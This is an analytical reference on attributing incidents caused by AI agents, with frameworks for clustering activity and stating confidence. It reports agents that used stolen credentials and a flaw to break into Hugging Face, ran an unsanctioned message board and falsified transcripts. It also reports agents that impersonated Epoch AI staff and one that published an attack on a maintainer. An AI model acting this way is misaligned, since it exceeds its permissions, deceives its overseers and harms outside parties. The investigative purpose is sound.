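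The Record noticed that the companies' first accounts of the break-in differed, which could have meant that they were describing two separate intrusions. OpenAI mentioned stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later report largely reconciles the two accounts by describing how agents obtained credentials that let them write to Hugging Face and then published a dataset that exploited a flaw.

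### What outsiders checked

OpenAI's admission exposed it to blame and possible legal claims, and the victim's own evidence matched the admission. This makes it very hard to doubt who the developer and deployer were. The details are less certain because most of the people who checked them depended on OpenAI for access.

OpenAI writes that it engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to "validate key findings". This phrase is too general to show which findings CrowdStrike checked or what records it saw. OpenAI also describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist its outside lawyers. Readers therefore cannot assess the check from OpenAI's description.

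METR's review is much easier to judge because METR describes its access. OpenAI gave METR's investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to an unsanctioned message board, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and raw reasoning. After METR pointed out gaps in its second private report, OpenAI invited the investigators back on 15 August and gave them a more complete set of transcripts.

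METR still lacked a small fraction of the activity. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted API credits and used about $400,000 worth. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

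These limits matter more for the details than for the attribution. OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent more than a thousand long transcripts that incriminated its own agents. Redwood Research found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, which casts doubt on individual commands but gives little reason to question whose agents they were.

METR's access also changed the account of what the agents were trying to do. On 22 July, Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) reported that the agent had gone to Hugging Face for the evaluation's answer sheet. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, and seemed less focused on stealing answers. It also found that some agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, which is good evidence that OpenAI had not told them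 to do so.

Some evidence came from outside the two companies' internal records. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a security vendor describes files its monitoring found in two public repositories where the agent stored material. The vendor listed 544 files and retrieved 510. Their upload times run from 17:01 UTC on 11 July to 01:38 UTC on 12 July, a period when agents were expanding their access, according to OpenAI's report. The files cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, so they corroborate only part of the timeline. The vendor's summary follows the companies' accounts of who ran the models and says the models were "allegedly" under evaluation.

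METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. Outsiders still have to take OpenAI's word that the incident did not affect customer data, and rely on its account of what its staff knew on 19 and 20 July and of its plans for the internal model. OpenAI elsewhere calls this model "Internal Model 1" and METR calls it the "highly-persistent internal model", so someone comparing the reports could easily think they describe two different models.

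### Truesec's doubts

The cybersecurity company Truesec questioned the media's account of the intrusion in *Rogue AI Agent Allegedly Hack Hugging Face*, which cites nothing later than 24 July, a month before METR published its review. Despite the "allegedly" in the title, Truesec accepts that the attack appears to have come from an agent run by OpenAI. It doubts that the incident was evidence of a new kind of threat.

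Truesec points out that most of the information came from two companies with a stake in the story. OpenAI might want to emphasise its model's abilities and draw attention away from its security practices. Hugging Face, which invests in open-source AI, might want to show the advantages of the open model it used in its investigation. These interests justify scepticism when either company calls the incident unprecedented or draws lessons about open models. But they give little reason to doubt the attribution, since both companies accept it even though, by Truesec's account, their interests differ.

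Truesec also saw nothing in the reports that a human attacker could not have done. This does little to weaken the system claim, because the stronger evidence for it was the volume and pattern of the activity, and later the agents' own transcripts, rather than the attackers' skill.

Later evidence supports Truesec's suspicion that OpenAI's controls were inadequate. Truesec suspected this because the agents had run for days without anyone stopping them. OpenAI has since disclosed that its on-call staff decided on 27 June that they did not need to stop the evaluation, although they knew that agents were using the package server as a message board.

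### Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs

The Hugging Face attribution is unusually strong because the victim and the company that ran the agents each had records to compare. Epoch AI, a research organisation that owns the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, had a similar match confirming who deployed the agents that probed its website in October 2026, but not which model they used. Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events involving Trajectory Labs, a company that was running an alignment evaluation. Epoch says the agents impersonated its staff but accessed no private data.

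The most detailed press account is from AndreyEx, a Russian-language website that draws on a report by BleepingComputer and is a weak source. According to this account, about 40 agents started looking for administrators' credentials and private evaluation logs on 20 October. Epoch noticed and set up a "hotline" through which agents could write to its staff. In three hours, Epoch received 487 messages, along with 36,411 requests to an address it had prepared as a test. In some of the messages, the senders claimed to be Epoch employees, so attributing the activity by self-identification would have pointed to the victim.

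According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, Trajectory Labs discovered the activity while rereading its agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. This is strong evidence for the deployer claim because Trajectory Labs volunteered an admission that reflected badly on it. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs acknowledged having neither Epoch's permission nor enough safeguards. The companies then moved the test to a copy of the website. When some agents returned to the real site, Epoch told Trajectory Labs about such visits, so both companies could compare what they saw.

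The claim that the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, has much less support. It comes from Trajectory Labs, and Epoch said it could not independently verify this. Trajectory Labs is probably right, since a company that sets up an experiment normally knows which model it is paying for. It could still have mislabelled a run or sent some requests to another model by mistake. Until someone else checks, the accurate wording is "agents that, according to Trajectory Labs, ran on Gemini 4 Argon".

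Google may be able to confirm which model the agents used. TecnoAndroid reports that the safeguards in the model's API were active during the tests, which suggests that the agents used a hosted model. If Google was the host, Epoch could send it the times of several hotline messages and the text of one, then ask for the text of the others. With Trajectory Labs' consent, Google could search that company's account and report which model produced the messages. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that Google knew about the test, but that does not confirm which model was used.

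Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that Google lost control of its Gemini AIs. Even if Trajectory Labs named the right model, Google only developed it. Trajectory Labs deployed the agents and was responsible for controlling the experiment.

The evidence on intent is mixed. Trajectory Labs asked the agents for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. It says it never asked them to break into anything or impersonate anyone. An outsider with the full prompts could check that claim.

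From 26 October, Epoch took part in further tests knowing that the agents would have internet access. AndreyEx reports more than 65,000 requests to the test address in that phase. Adding these to the requests of 20 October would overstate the activity that Epoch had not agreed to by a factor of nearly three.

### The "MJ Rathbun" statement

Epoch knew which company was making the admission, but in the "MJ Rathbun" case of February 2026, the person who claimed to have run the agent stayed anonymous. An agent using that name had offered code to an open-source project. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, the agent published an article attacking him. Someone later posted a statement claiming to be the agent's operator, which here means its deployer.

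*Hit Agent*, a commentary drafted with AI assistance, reproduces parts of the statement from comments on the discussion site Hacker News. These second-hand extracts support only cautious conclusions. The statement's writer claimed to be human and refused to give a name. They said they had run the agent in an isolated virtual machine and had given it several accounts of its own but none of theirs. They said its task was to find and fix bugs in scientific open-source projects. They also apologised to Shambaugh.

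One Hacker News commenter asked why anyone should believe the statement, since an agent could have written the same words. The objection is sound because an agent can post from its own accounts and quote any instructions it can read, so neither would prove that a person wrote the statement. Unpublished details about the agent's setup could rule out a stranger seeking attention, if someone could check them, but not the agent itself.

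If the statement is genuine, it supports the claim that MJ Rathbun was an AI agent and means that some person deployed it, but it does not identify that person. The extracts do not name a model or developer either.

The agent's stated task did not include attacking anyone, which suggests that the deployer did not order the article. But the deployer had a reason to play down their part. Another Hacker News comment quotes the agent's personality file, which included instructions to have strong opinions and described the agent as a programming "God". If the file is authentic, the deployer encouraged a combative style without necessarily wanting an attack on Shambaugh.

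*Hit Agent* states as fact that no human reviewed the article before the agent published it. Only the deployer, or someone with the agent's records, could know that. A careful writer would attribute the claim to the purported operator or leave the question open.

The writer could have provided better proof, without publishing their name, by sending a trusted third party a message from one of their own accounts with a bill for the virtual machine or the model access. This would have been hard for the agent to produce because, according to the statement, it had no access to those accounts. The model's host could then have checked whether the account that paid the bill had also run the agent's sessions.

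Shambaugh had no such proof. *Hit Agent* credits him with considering several scenarios and giving each a probability, which was better than accepting or rejecting the statement outright.

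## Grouping activity before naming anyone

An observer who can't get a company to search its logs can still work out which events belong together. Threat analysts, who investigate the groups behind cyberattacks, usually do this before they ask who was responsible. The result is an activity cluster, a set of events they judge to be related.

The security company Mandiant, now part of Google, calls this grouping step tactical attribution. Collier and Ronis (2023), in *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution*, write that no higher level of attribution is possible without it.

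Grouping comes first because a clue about identity applies only to events in the same group. Suppose agents have edited twelve wikis, and one wiki's log contains a visit from a company's address. The visit is evidence about the other eleven wikis only if the same group of agents edited all twelve. An analyst who starts with the company's name may list every wiki where that name appears, then treat the length of the list as evidence against the company.

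### Unit 42's three levels

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its Attribution Framework in 2025 to replace a practice that relied heavily on a few researchers and caused confusion over names. Under the framework, activity can pass through three levels, and most of it starts without a known actor.

The first level is the activity cluster, which normally needs at least two related events. The events may share an indicator, such as a file or address, use similar methods, target the same kind of victim or happen close together in time. Analysts have to write down why they think the link is more than a coincidence. In Unit 42's example, one bank receives a malicious email attachment, a second bank finds the same file on its systems, and a blog post connects the file to a suspected campaign. This is enough to form a cluster, even if nobody knows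 who sent the email.

Unit 42 promotes a cluster to a temporary threat group when its analysts are confident that a single actor is behind it. They first watch the activity for at least six months to avoid combining unrelated, opportunistic attacks. They look for exact commands and settings, similarities in code structure, and patterns in domain registration. They also check whether the victims simply had the same software flaw, in which case any attacker might have chosen them. A sudden change of methods or targets may mean several actors are involved, so analysts investigate it before promoting the cluster.

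The third level, a named actor, requires high confidence and strong evidence from several reliable sources, such as Unit 42's own monitoring data, trusted partners and corroborated public reports. Analysts need several pieces of evidence for each part of the Diamond Model, a four-part description of an intrusion. The actor's methods should differ from those of other known actors, its infrastructure should ideally be its own, and its activity should span several campaigns. Analysts must also know its motive.

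Before each promotion, a small board drawn from several of Unit 42's research teams checks whether the findings are accurate and whether the analysts have missed a chance to learn more. Analysts also grade every piece of evidence for the reliability of its source and the credibility of its content. These checks should catch one researcher's mistakes, but the board is internal and sees the same company's data.

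Promoting a cluster of activity to a named actor can be slow. According to Anvilogic, a security company, Unit 42 first published a cluster called CL-STA-0043 in June 2023, made it a temporary group in May 2024, and later named the actor Phantom Taurus. Unit 42 took longer with malware called Bookworm. It described the malware in 2015, connected that activity to a group called Stately Taurus in 2023, and completed the link between the group and the malware in 2025.

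The six-month rule fits agents badly. The DseWiki agents were active for about six weeks, so they could not have become a temporary group under that rule. Unit 42 allows earlier promotion when a major incident yields a large amount of good data, and the thousands of posts on the wiki come closer to meeting that exception. Even six months of similar behaviour wouldn't necessarily help, because it could come from many customers using one model.

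### Provisional names, mergers and splits

Several companies give a cluster a provisional name so that they can publish what they know before they have identified anyone.

| Provisional name | Used by | What it claims | What can end its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CRI-0001 | Unit 42 | The events belong together; the motive is probably criminal | Promotion, or combination with another cluster |
| TGR-STA-0001 | Unit 42 | One actor is responsible; a state probably sponsors it | Promotion to a named actor |
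| UNC2452 | Mandiant | The events belong together; the actor is uncategorised | Merger with a known group, or a new name |
| Storm-0257 | Microsoft | The events belong together; the actor is still in development | High confidence about the actor's origin or identity |

Unit 42's names can include a judgement about motive from the start, although analysts can use "UNK" when the motive is unknown. UNC and Storm names leave motive out, which suits AI agent activity better because intent is usually the hardest claim to support.

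Mandiant used the name UNC2452 shortly after the 2020 compromise of SolarWinds software. Collier and Ronis say this let the company publish useful findings quickly. Mandiant merged the cluster with the known group APT29 many months later. Google has since renamed established groups. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) lists APT29 as ICE RELIC, where the second word indicates Russia, but keeps UNC for clusters in the early stages of investigation.

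Microsoft (2023) uses "Storm" and a four-digit number in the same way. Before giving an actor a full name, Microsoft aims to learn about the actor's infrastructure, tools, victims and motive. It may then merge the cluster into an existing actor, which widens that actor's definition, or combine several clusters into a new actor. Some Storm names may last indefinitely.

Collier and Ronis warn that if analysts demand too much evidence before merging clusters, the people who rely on their work will struggle to deal with important threats in time. Careless merging is also a problem, and they say the threat actor name "Winnti" lost much of its meaning because security organisations grouped activity inconsistently and didn't collaborate. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* describes the company's intermediate option, which is to label activity that may belong to a known group but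 doesn't yet justify a merger.

Analysts split a group when new evidence shows that it combines unrelated events. They often group such events by mistake because the events share a victim. VPN Central's *Three China-linked clusters hit Southeast Asian government in coordinated 2025 espionage campaign* reports that Unit 42 found three separate clusters inside one government target, some of them active at the same time.

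Two organisations may also group the same activity differently. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, notes that the groups they define may overlap only partly. Google Threat Intelligence Group says this is because no two organisations can see exactly the same activity. The people who searched for sites related to DseWiki also produced lists of different lengths. An analyst who combines such lists should check each site's link to the cluster rather than add the totals, which would count some sites twice.

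### The Diamond Model and agents

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) describes each event by four features: the adversary, the capability used, the infrastructure it was used over, and the victim. Analysts attach a confidence value to each feature and leave unknown ones blank, which shows them what to look for next.

| Corner | In an ordinary intrusion | For an agent | On DseWiki |
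|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | The hacker, or whoever benefits | The deployer, with the developer recorded separately | OpenAI, which called the agents its own |
| Capability | Malware and techniques | The model, harness, tools and working habits | Agents exchanging answers to timed questions |
| Infrastructure | Servers, domains and email accounts | Cloud machines, accounts, credentials and borrowed websites | Microsoft Azure addresses and the wiki itself |
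| Victim | The people attacked and their systems | The same | The wiki's owner |

The wiki appears as both victim and infrastructure because agents used it to communicate. Caltagirone and colleagues note that a victim's system in one event can become infrastructure in the next. An analyst who lists such a website only as infrastructure may forget to warn its owner.

The adversary corner needs more care because the original model assumes that every adversary is pursuing an intended goal. When an agent carried out the activity, naming the deployer there should leave open whether the deployer intended it.

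According to Caltagirone and colleagues, the right way to group events depends on the question being asked. Analysts define their question, then choose the features that matter and give each a weight above zero and up to one. Features that identify a common attacker may not identify the common author of some malware. Likewise, features that show that agents share a deployer may not show that they share a developer.

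In the invented Tarnwick case, a car-parts dealer's agent filled a wiki with prices. Suppose a travel agency's agent, which also runs on Tarnwick's model, leaves notes on a forum. The two agents write in the same style, but their harnesses and storage accounts differ. These invented weights give opposite answers to the two questions:

| Feature | Do they match? | Weight for "same developer?" | Weight for "same deployer?" |
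|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Yes | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Harness | No | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Storage account | No | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Matching weight ÷ total weight | | 1.0 ÷ 1.5 = 67% | 0.1 ÷ 1.8 = 6% |

The percentages measure similarity, not probability. Based on them, an analyst could reasonably put the two agents in the same group when studying Tarnwick's model and in separate groups when looking for whoever ran them.

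Shared models cause the most trouble for the capability corner. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025), a study of how distinctive attackers' behaviour is, notes that software can be characteristic of a group, particularly one that develops its own malware. But a hosted model is available to thousands of customers, and their agents share its characteristic behaviour. Analysts should therefore separate what the model probably contributed, such as phrasing, from what the deployer added, such as the task.

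Caltagirone and colleagues use the term "overfitting" for including unrelated events in a group, and warn that a shared public tool or hosting service can cause it. If an analyst wrongly adds a forum to the DseWiki cluster, the forum's addresses and phrases become new search terms, which may bring in more unrelated sites.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) distinguishes a campaign, in which attackers pursue a single objective, from a "global event", in which unrelated attackers run parallel campaigns with a similar theme, target or resource. The second category would be useful if a new model led many customers' agents to save notes on wikis, because the episodes would have a common cause but no common deployer.

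One deployer can also look like several if it changes models. Its agents may suddenly start writing and working differently, although the task and accounts stay the same. Unit 42 would treat a drastic change as a reason to suspect several actors, but for agents it could be a routine change of supplier. One operation can also use several models from the same supplier. The Hugging Face intrusion involved two OpenAI models, whose agents used the same message board, so grouping by model would have split the operation in two.

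Cloud machines provide weaker infrastructure evidence because they may exist for only minutes, after which another customer can receive the same IP address. Unit 42 gives IP addresses a low default credibility score partly because their connection to a service can change quickly. Two uses of the same address within a few minutes are much stronger evidence of a link than two uses a month apart. Private storage accounts usually make better links because they last longer and fewer people can use them.

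A shared secret key doesn't prove that the same agents, or even the same model, carried out two runs. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it in a separate evaluation run. The key proves only that the two runs are connected.

### The May tokens and the July intrusion

On 26 May 2026, agents in an OpenAI research workload found six Hugging Face access tokens that had leaked onto the public internet. Such tokens let software act through a user's account. The agents used them to send requests to create a repository on Hugging Face, and one agent set up a small web application there. OpenAI says the workload was unrelated to the July intrusion and that it has no evidence connecting the two.

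An outsider who grouped events by developer and victim would have treated the two incidents as one. In both, agents that OpenAI built and ran used exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. The three-day intrusion would then have looked like a campaign of about seven weeks, and Hugging Face might have searched for an intruder who had been in its systems since May.

| Feature | 26 May | July | What the comparison supports |
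|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and deployer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Almost nothing, since this is true of all OpenAI's internal runs |
| Victim | Hugging Face | Hugging Face and others | Little, because many agents have reasons to visit Hugging Face |
| Credentials | Six exposed user tokens | Exposed user credentials, then others from Hugging Face's own systems | One cluster, if several were the same |
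| Route to the internet | A web cache OpenAI provided | Mainly an internal package server | Two clusters, weakly |
| Task | An unrelated research workload | Cybersecurity evaluations | Two clusters |
| Communication | No known contact with the July agents | A message board shared between runs | Two clusters, if OpenAI's records are complete |

Separate runs alone would not justify two clusters, because the July intrusion also involved many runs. Agents in those runs passed credentials and results to one another, and later runs built on earlier work. Caltagirone and colleagues distinguish an activity thread, whose events are causally related, from an activity group, whose events may only be similar. The July runs have known causal links to one another, but the 26 May activity is linked to them only by resemblance.

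A message from the May agents that the July agents read would be good evidence for one cluster, as would a repository from May that the July agents reused. A private account used in both periods would also be strong evidence.

Shared exposed tokens would be weaker evidence, and their strength would depend on how many matched. OpenAI reports that agents found six tokens on 26 May and an agent found 14 user credentials on 10 July. If 200 exposed credentials were available and each group picked its own at random, at least one would match about 36% of the time, but three or more would match only about 0.5% of the time. One match would therefore prove little. Even three would be less conclusive than this calculation suggests, because agents with similar training may search the same places.

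An analyst would want to see different tasks, no messages between the groups, and no shared files or private accounts to justify two clusters. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's records for most of this, and "no evidence" of a connection does not prove there was none. It is still better to record two clusters and note that they may be related, because the known similarities would be common among OpenAI's agents.

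The May and July activity may also be linked through training. OpenAI says it trained some of the July agents during the period when earlier agents had an unintended message board and internet access, so the July agents may have learned habits from that period. That would be a reason to group the clusters into a broader family with related training, but it would not show that the July agents continued the work of 26 May.

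Grouping all the May token use together would be another mistake. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used an exposed Hugging Face token while looking for a missing file. Another agent in the same experiment had asked for that file on the message board the day before. The 13 May episode therefore belongs with the early message-board activity. OpenAI's "no evidence" statement covers only 26 May, so an analyst shouldn't extend it to 13 May.

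Hugging Face could still list all three episodes together to see which exposed tokens agents had used. That list would help it protect its users, but it shouldn't serve as the timeline of a single intrusion.

### A neutral name for unattributed agent activity

This naming scheme is this reference's own suggestion. Each cluster gets a name such as AAC-2026-0007, which combines AAC for "agent activity cluster", the year an analyst opened the record and a serial number. The name contains no company, model, country or motive.

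Anyone who uses a label such as "the OpenAI wiki agents" repeats the claim about the developer, even after a correction. A label copied from an account name, such as "the TarnwickResearcher cluster", causes the same problem. To avoid bias, Google Threat Intelligence Group randomly generates the first word of an actor's name when no earlier name exists. A serial number also avoids this bias but is harder to remember, so the record should list any popular nickname as an alias.

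1. Open a cluster for two or more related events, and write down why they belong together.
2. Record the system, model, developer, deployer and intent claims separately, with the evidence and date for each. A company's name can appear here.
3. List weaker connections as "possibly related" without merging the clusters.
4. After a merger, keep the older name and list the other as an alias.
5. After a split, retire the old name and give each part a new one. Otherwise readers may think an old report about the whole cluster refers to only one part.
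6. Keep the name after identifying the developer or deployer, so that earlier reports remain easy to find.

Under this scheme, the 26 May activity might be AAC-2026-0011 and the July intrusion AAC-2026-0019. Both records would name OpenAI as developer and deployer, and each would list the other cluster as possibly related. If Hugging Face later found that the July agents had used the repository from May, an analyst could merge the two clusters under AAC-2026-0011 and record the reason and date.

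## Confidence labels and what they mean

An analyst who has recorded the five claims separately still has to say how sure they are of each. This can mean likelihood, which is how probable they think the claim is, or confidence, which is how good they think the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement are.

Suppose a wiki contains one short edit by an account called "TarnwickResearcher", and nobody has kept a server log. The analyst knows that Tarnwick sells more model access than its rivals and guesses that few people would bother to fake its name, so they put the chance that a Tarnwick model wrote the edit at 70%. The claim is likely, but the evidence is so weak that a single log entry could move the estimate to 20% or 98%.

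On the second wiki, the company that supplied the harness shares its complete records. Exactly ten agents, all with the same task, had the page open when the edit appeared. Seven used Tarnwick's model and three used a rival's, and nothing shows which of the ten wrote the edit. The chance that Tarnwick's model wrote it is again 70%, but this time the evidence is strong.

The first analyst has good reason to keep looking for traces before saying anything about Tarnwick. The second would gain little from another week of searching public pages, because only a record of what each agent did could change the estimate much.

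### The seven bands of Directive 203

American intelligence agencies share one scale for likelihood. It appears in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies. Analysts who express likelihood in words must use one of two sets:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
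| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets of probability terms, and those who do must add a note that the paired terms mean the same thing. Neighbouring bands share an endpoint, so a probability of exactly 80% could be "likely" or "very likely". No band includes 0% or 100%.

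ODNI writes in its directive that confidence in a judgement may rest on the logic and evidence behind it, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic. The directive does not assign percentages to confidence. It gives "high confidence" as an example but does not define high, moderate or low, so anyone who uses these levels should define them.

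Analysts must not state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A reader of "we have high confidence that OpenAI likely ran the agents" could easily remember "high" and forget "likely".

Leaving out the likelihood can make a judgment sound certain. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* examines an American intelligence estimate in which analysts judged "with high confidence" that Iran would not be able to produce enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. They gave no probability, and their phrase "will not" implies certainty about a future event. Attributions often omit the probability too, and saying that a developer "was" responsible implies certainty about a past event.

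ODNI also expects analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should say what new evidence would change a judgement and, if they have revised an earlier one, why. Independent researchers can easily do the same, and these habits matter more for agents than for most subjects because a company can release its logs at any time.

### How readers understand the words

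A shared scale helps only if readers interpret its words as the writer intended. An early survey of 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers found reasonable agreement about "likely", "probable" and stronger terms, but no satisfactory agreement about "possible". Readers therefore learn very little from a phrase such as "agents possibly linked to OpenAI" about how probable the link is.

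In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the directive's probability terms in an online experiment with 924 participants. Some saw the percentage range in brackets after each term. Others could open a table of the ranges in a new window, or see the range by moving the mouse over the term. A control group saw only the terms.

On average, the control group's interpretations matched the directive 32% of the time, compared with 66% when the range appeared in brackets. Neither the separate table nor the mouse-over text helped much, so a key at the end of an attribution report probably does little good.

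Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found a similar benefit in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, which covered 24 countries and 17 languages. Members of the public read statements from IPCC reports and took the probability words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their interpretations closer to the intended ones.

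Writers should put the numerical range next to the word every time, as in "very likely (80–95%)". Even with the range shown, about a third of interpretations in the Wintle experiment did not match the directive.

### Grading each piece of evidence

Confidence in a judgement depends on the quality of many separate pieces of evidence, which analysts often grade with the Admiralty code. They give each source a letter and its information a number. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes the code in its *AIS Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* as a system for evaluating human intelligence, meaning information that people supply. The labels here follow Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework*, and the explanations follow Unit 42.

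| Letter | Source reliability | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubts; a history of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubts; a history of mostly valid information |
| C | Fairly reliable | Doubts; has provided valid information before |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubts; has provided valid information before |
| E | Unreliable | Lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competence; a history of invalid information |
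| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Too little information to evaluate the source |

| Number | Credibility of the information | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Independent sources confirm it; logical and consistent with other information |
| 2 | Probably true | Unconfirmed; logical and consistent with other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | Unconfirmed; reasonably logical and agrees with some other information |
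| 4 | Doubtful | Unconfirmed; possible but not logical, with no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | Unconfirmed; not logical, and other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No basis for evaluating it |

F and 6 mean "cannot be judged", not "worst". A stranger who emails a server log to an investigator is rated F until somebody learns more about them, while E is for a source with a record of being wrong.

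The right grade for an item depends on which claim the analyst is using it to support. A wiki's edit history is a good source for the claim that an account called "OpenAIResearcher" made an edit, and might deserve an A or B. For the claim that OpenAI built the agent, the source is whoever chose the account name. That source is an F, and the information is at best a 3 until other evidence supports it. An analyst who gives the whole item one good grade is wrongly treating a reliable record of the account name as reliable evidence of who developed the agent.

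Unit 42 gives routine kinds of evidence a default grade, which its analysts can change if they write down why. Data from its own monitoring starts at A, but analysts lower the grade if someone may have interfered with the logging. An IP address starts at 4, but can get a better grade if, for example, it is written into malware that is communicating with it during a live incident. By the same reasoning, an address on OpenAI's published list for its page-fetching tool deserves a better grade than an ordinary Azure address.

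Evidence graded A2 counts much more toward an attribution than evidence graded C3. Unit 42's analysts then combine everything into a single confidence assessment, worded according to the American intelligence standard. The framework gives no formula for this last step, so two careful analysts could give the same scoresheet different labels.

The same code can also mean different things in different companies' reports. Unit 42 uses the number to rate whether other sources can corroborate the information, while Trend Micro uses it to rate how strongly the information connects to the actor. A well-corroborated file that many groups use could get a good number under Unit 42's approach and a poor one under Trend Micro's.

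### A single number for confidence

Organisations that exchange findings as data often need to express confidence as a number. *STIX™ Version 2.1* (2019), from the standards body OASIS, is a format for sharing threat data. During its drafting, Sarah Kelley of the Center for Internet Security circulated a proposal for an optional value, a whole number from 0 to 100, that would express the producer's confidence that their data was correct.

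EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties*, the documentation for a commercial threat intelligence product, maps confidence numbers to words. The last column shows the number the product exports for each level. EclecticIQ says these numbers follow the conversion tables in the specification.

| STIX value received | Level | STIX value exported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 1–29 | Low | 15 |
| 30–69 | Medium | 50 |
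| 70–100 | High | 85 |

If one analyst sends a confidence of 69 and another sends 70, the product passes them on as 50 and 85, turning a one-point difference into 35 points. The next recipient cannot tell that this happened because the exported object does not contain the original value.

Converting Admiralty grades creates further errors. dogesec, which works with threat data in this format, lists the usual conversion for the credibility number: 1 becomes 90, 2 becomes 70, 3 becomes 50, 4 becomes 30 and 5 becomes 10, while 6 leaves the field empty. It found no simple, standard way to include the full code. If a file carries only the converted number, a "probably true" report from an unreliable source (E2) gets 70, the same as one from a completely reliable source (A2).

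EclecticIQ's table puts 70 in the "high" level and 30 in "medium", so an IP address with Unit 42's default grade of 4, "doubtfully true", would be labeled medium confidence.

Converting a confidence label into an Admiralty grade can falsely suggest that information has been confirmed. John (2016), writing on an OASIS mailing list, described one tool that stores "high" as 100 and another that displays 100 as Admiralty grade 1. The second tool's user would think that other sources had confirmed the information, although nobody may have checked.

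Kelley also planned mappings for words of estimative probability, such as "likely", so a value of 70 could mean either that a claim is 70% probable or that the evidence for it is good. If both analysts used the field for likelihood, readers could not tell the two Tarnwick judgements apart. It is safer to use the field for confidence, say so in the object's description, and give the likelihood there in words and percentages.

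### Labelling the DseWiki evidence

In the invented DseWiki calculation, changing one assumption was enough to change the label. The result was about 97%, or "almost certain", when the analyst treated the names and tasks as independent clues, but it fell to about 91%, or "very likely", once the analyst allowed for a forger who would fake both.

Expressing the bands as odds makes them easier to compare with this kind of calculation. "Very likely" starts at 4:1 and "almost certain" at 19:1. An analyst starting from the lower result, 10:1, needs one more independent clue with a likelihood ratio of about 2 to reach "almost certain".

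Other reasonable assumptions keep the estimate in the same band or lower it further. Allowing for names that attracted OpenAI's visit gave about 83%, still "very likely", while lower starting odds gave 67%, only "likely". An analyst who cannot defend one set of assumptions should publish "very likely (80–95%)", name the assumption that would change it, and treat the disagreement between estimates as a reason for less than high confidence.

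The researchers who analysed the wiki used their own wording for confidence, writing on collusion.wiki that they had "strong reason to believe" these were OpenAI models and "reason to believe" OpenAI had deployed them internally. This wording correctly expresses more confidence that OpenAI developed the models than that it deployed them. But readers cannot tell whether "strong" refers to the probability or to the quality of the evidence.

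### A model statement

Here is how an outside observer could have described the DseWiki case on 4 September 2026, the day before OpenAI's admission. The percentages are judgements, not the output of a calculation. The confidence levels have these definitions:

- High: several independent kinds of evidence, with no gap likely to change the judgement.
- Moderate: good evidence, but with a gap or an assumption that could change the judgement.
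- Low: mostly indirect reasoning, or evidence that outsiders cannot check.

| Claim | Likelihood | Confidence and reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | It is almost certain (95–99%) that AI agents made most of the edits. | High. Thousands of messages answer one another and concern the same timed questions. | Signs that people or a simple script produced the messages |
| Model | It is very likely (80–95%) that the agents ran on an OpenAI model. Its name is unknown. | Moderate. OpenAI's page-fetching tool repeatedly visited the same pages, but no public log identifies a model. | A log from the model's host |
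| Developer | It is very likely (80–95%) that OpenAI developed the model. | Moderate. Several clues agree, but some may have a common cause. | Proof that someone copied the names and tasks |
| Deployer | It is likely (55–80%) that OpenAI ran the agents. | Low. The case against an outside customer depends on costs and safeguards that outsiders cannot check. | An admission, or account records |
| Intent | It is very unlikely (5–20%) that OpenAI intended the edits. | Moderate. The task apparently barred agents from writing to the web, but outsiders have not seen the full instructions. | The agents' instructions |

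The model and developer claims have the same likelihood because the evidence suggests only that the model is one of OpenAI's. A log containing the specific model's name would give the two claims different likelihoods.

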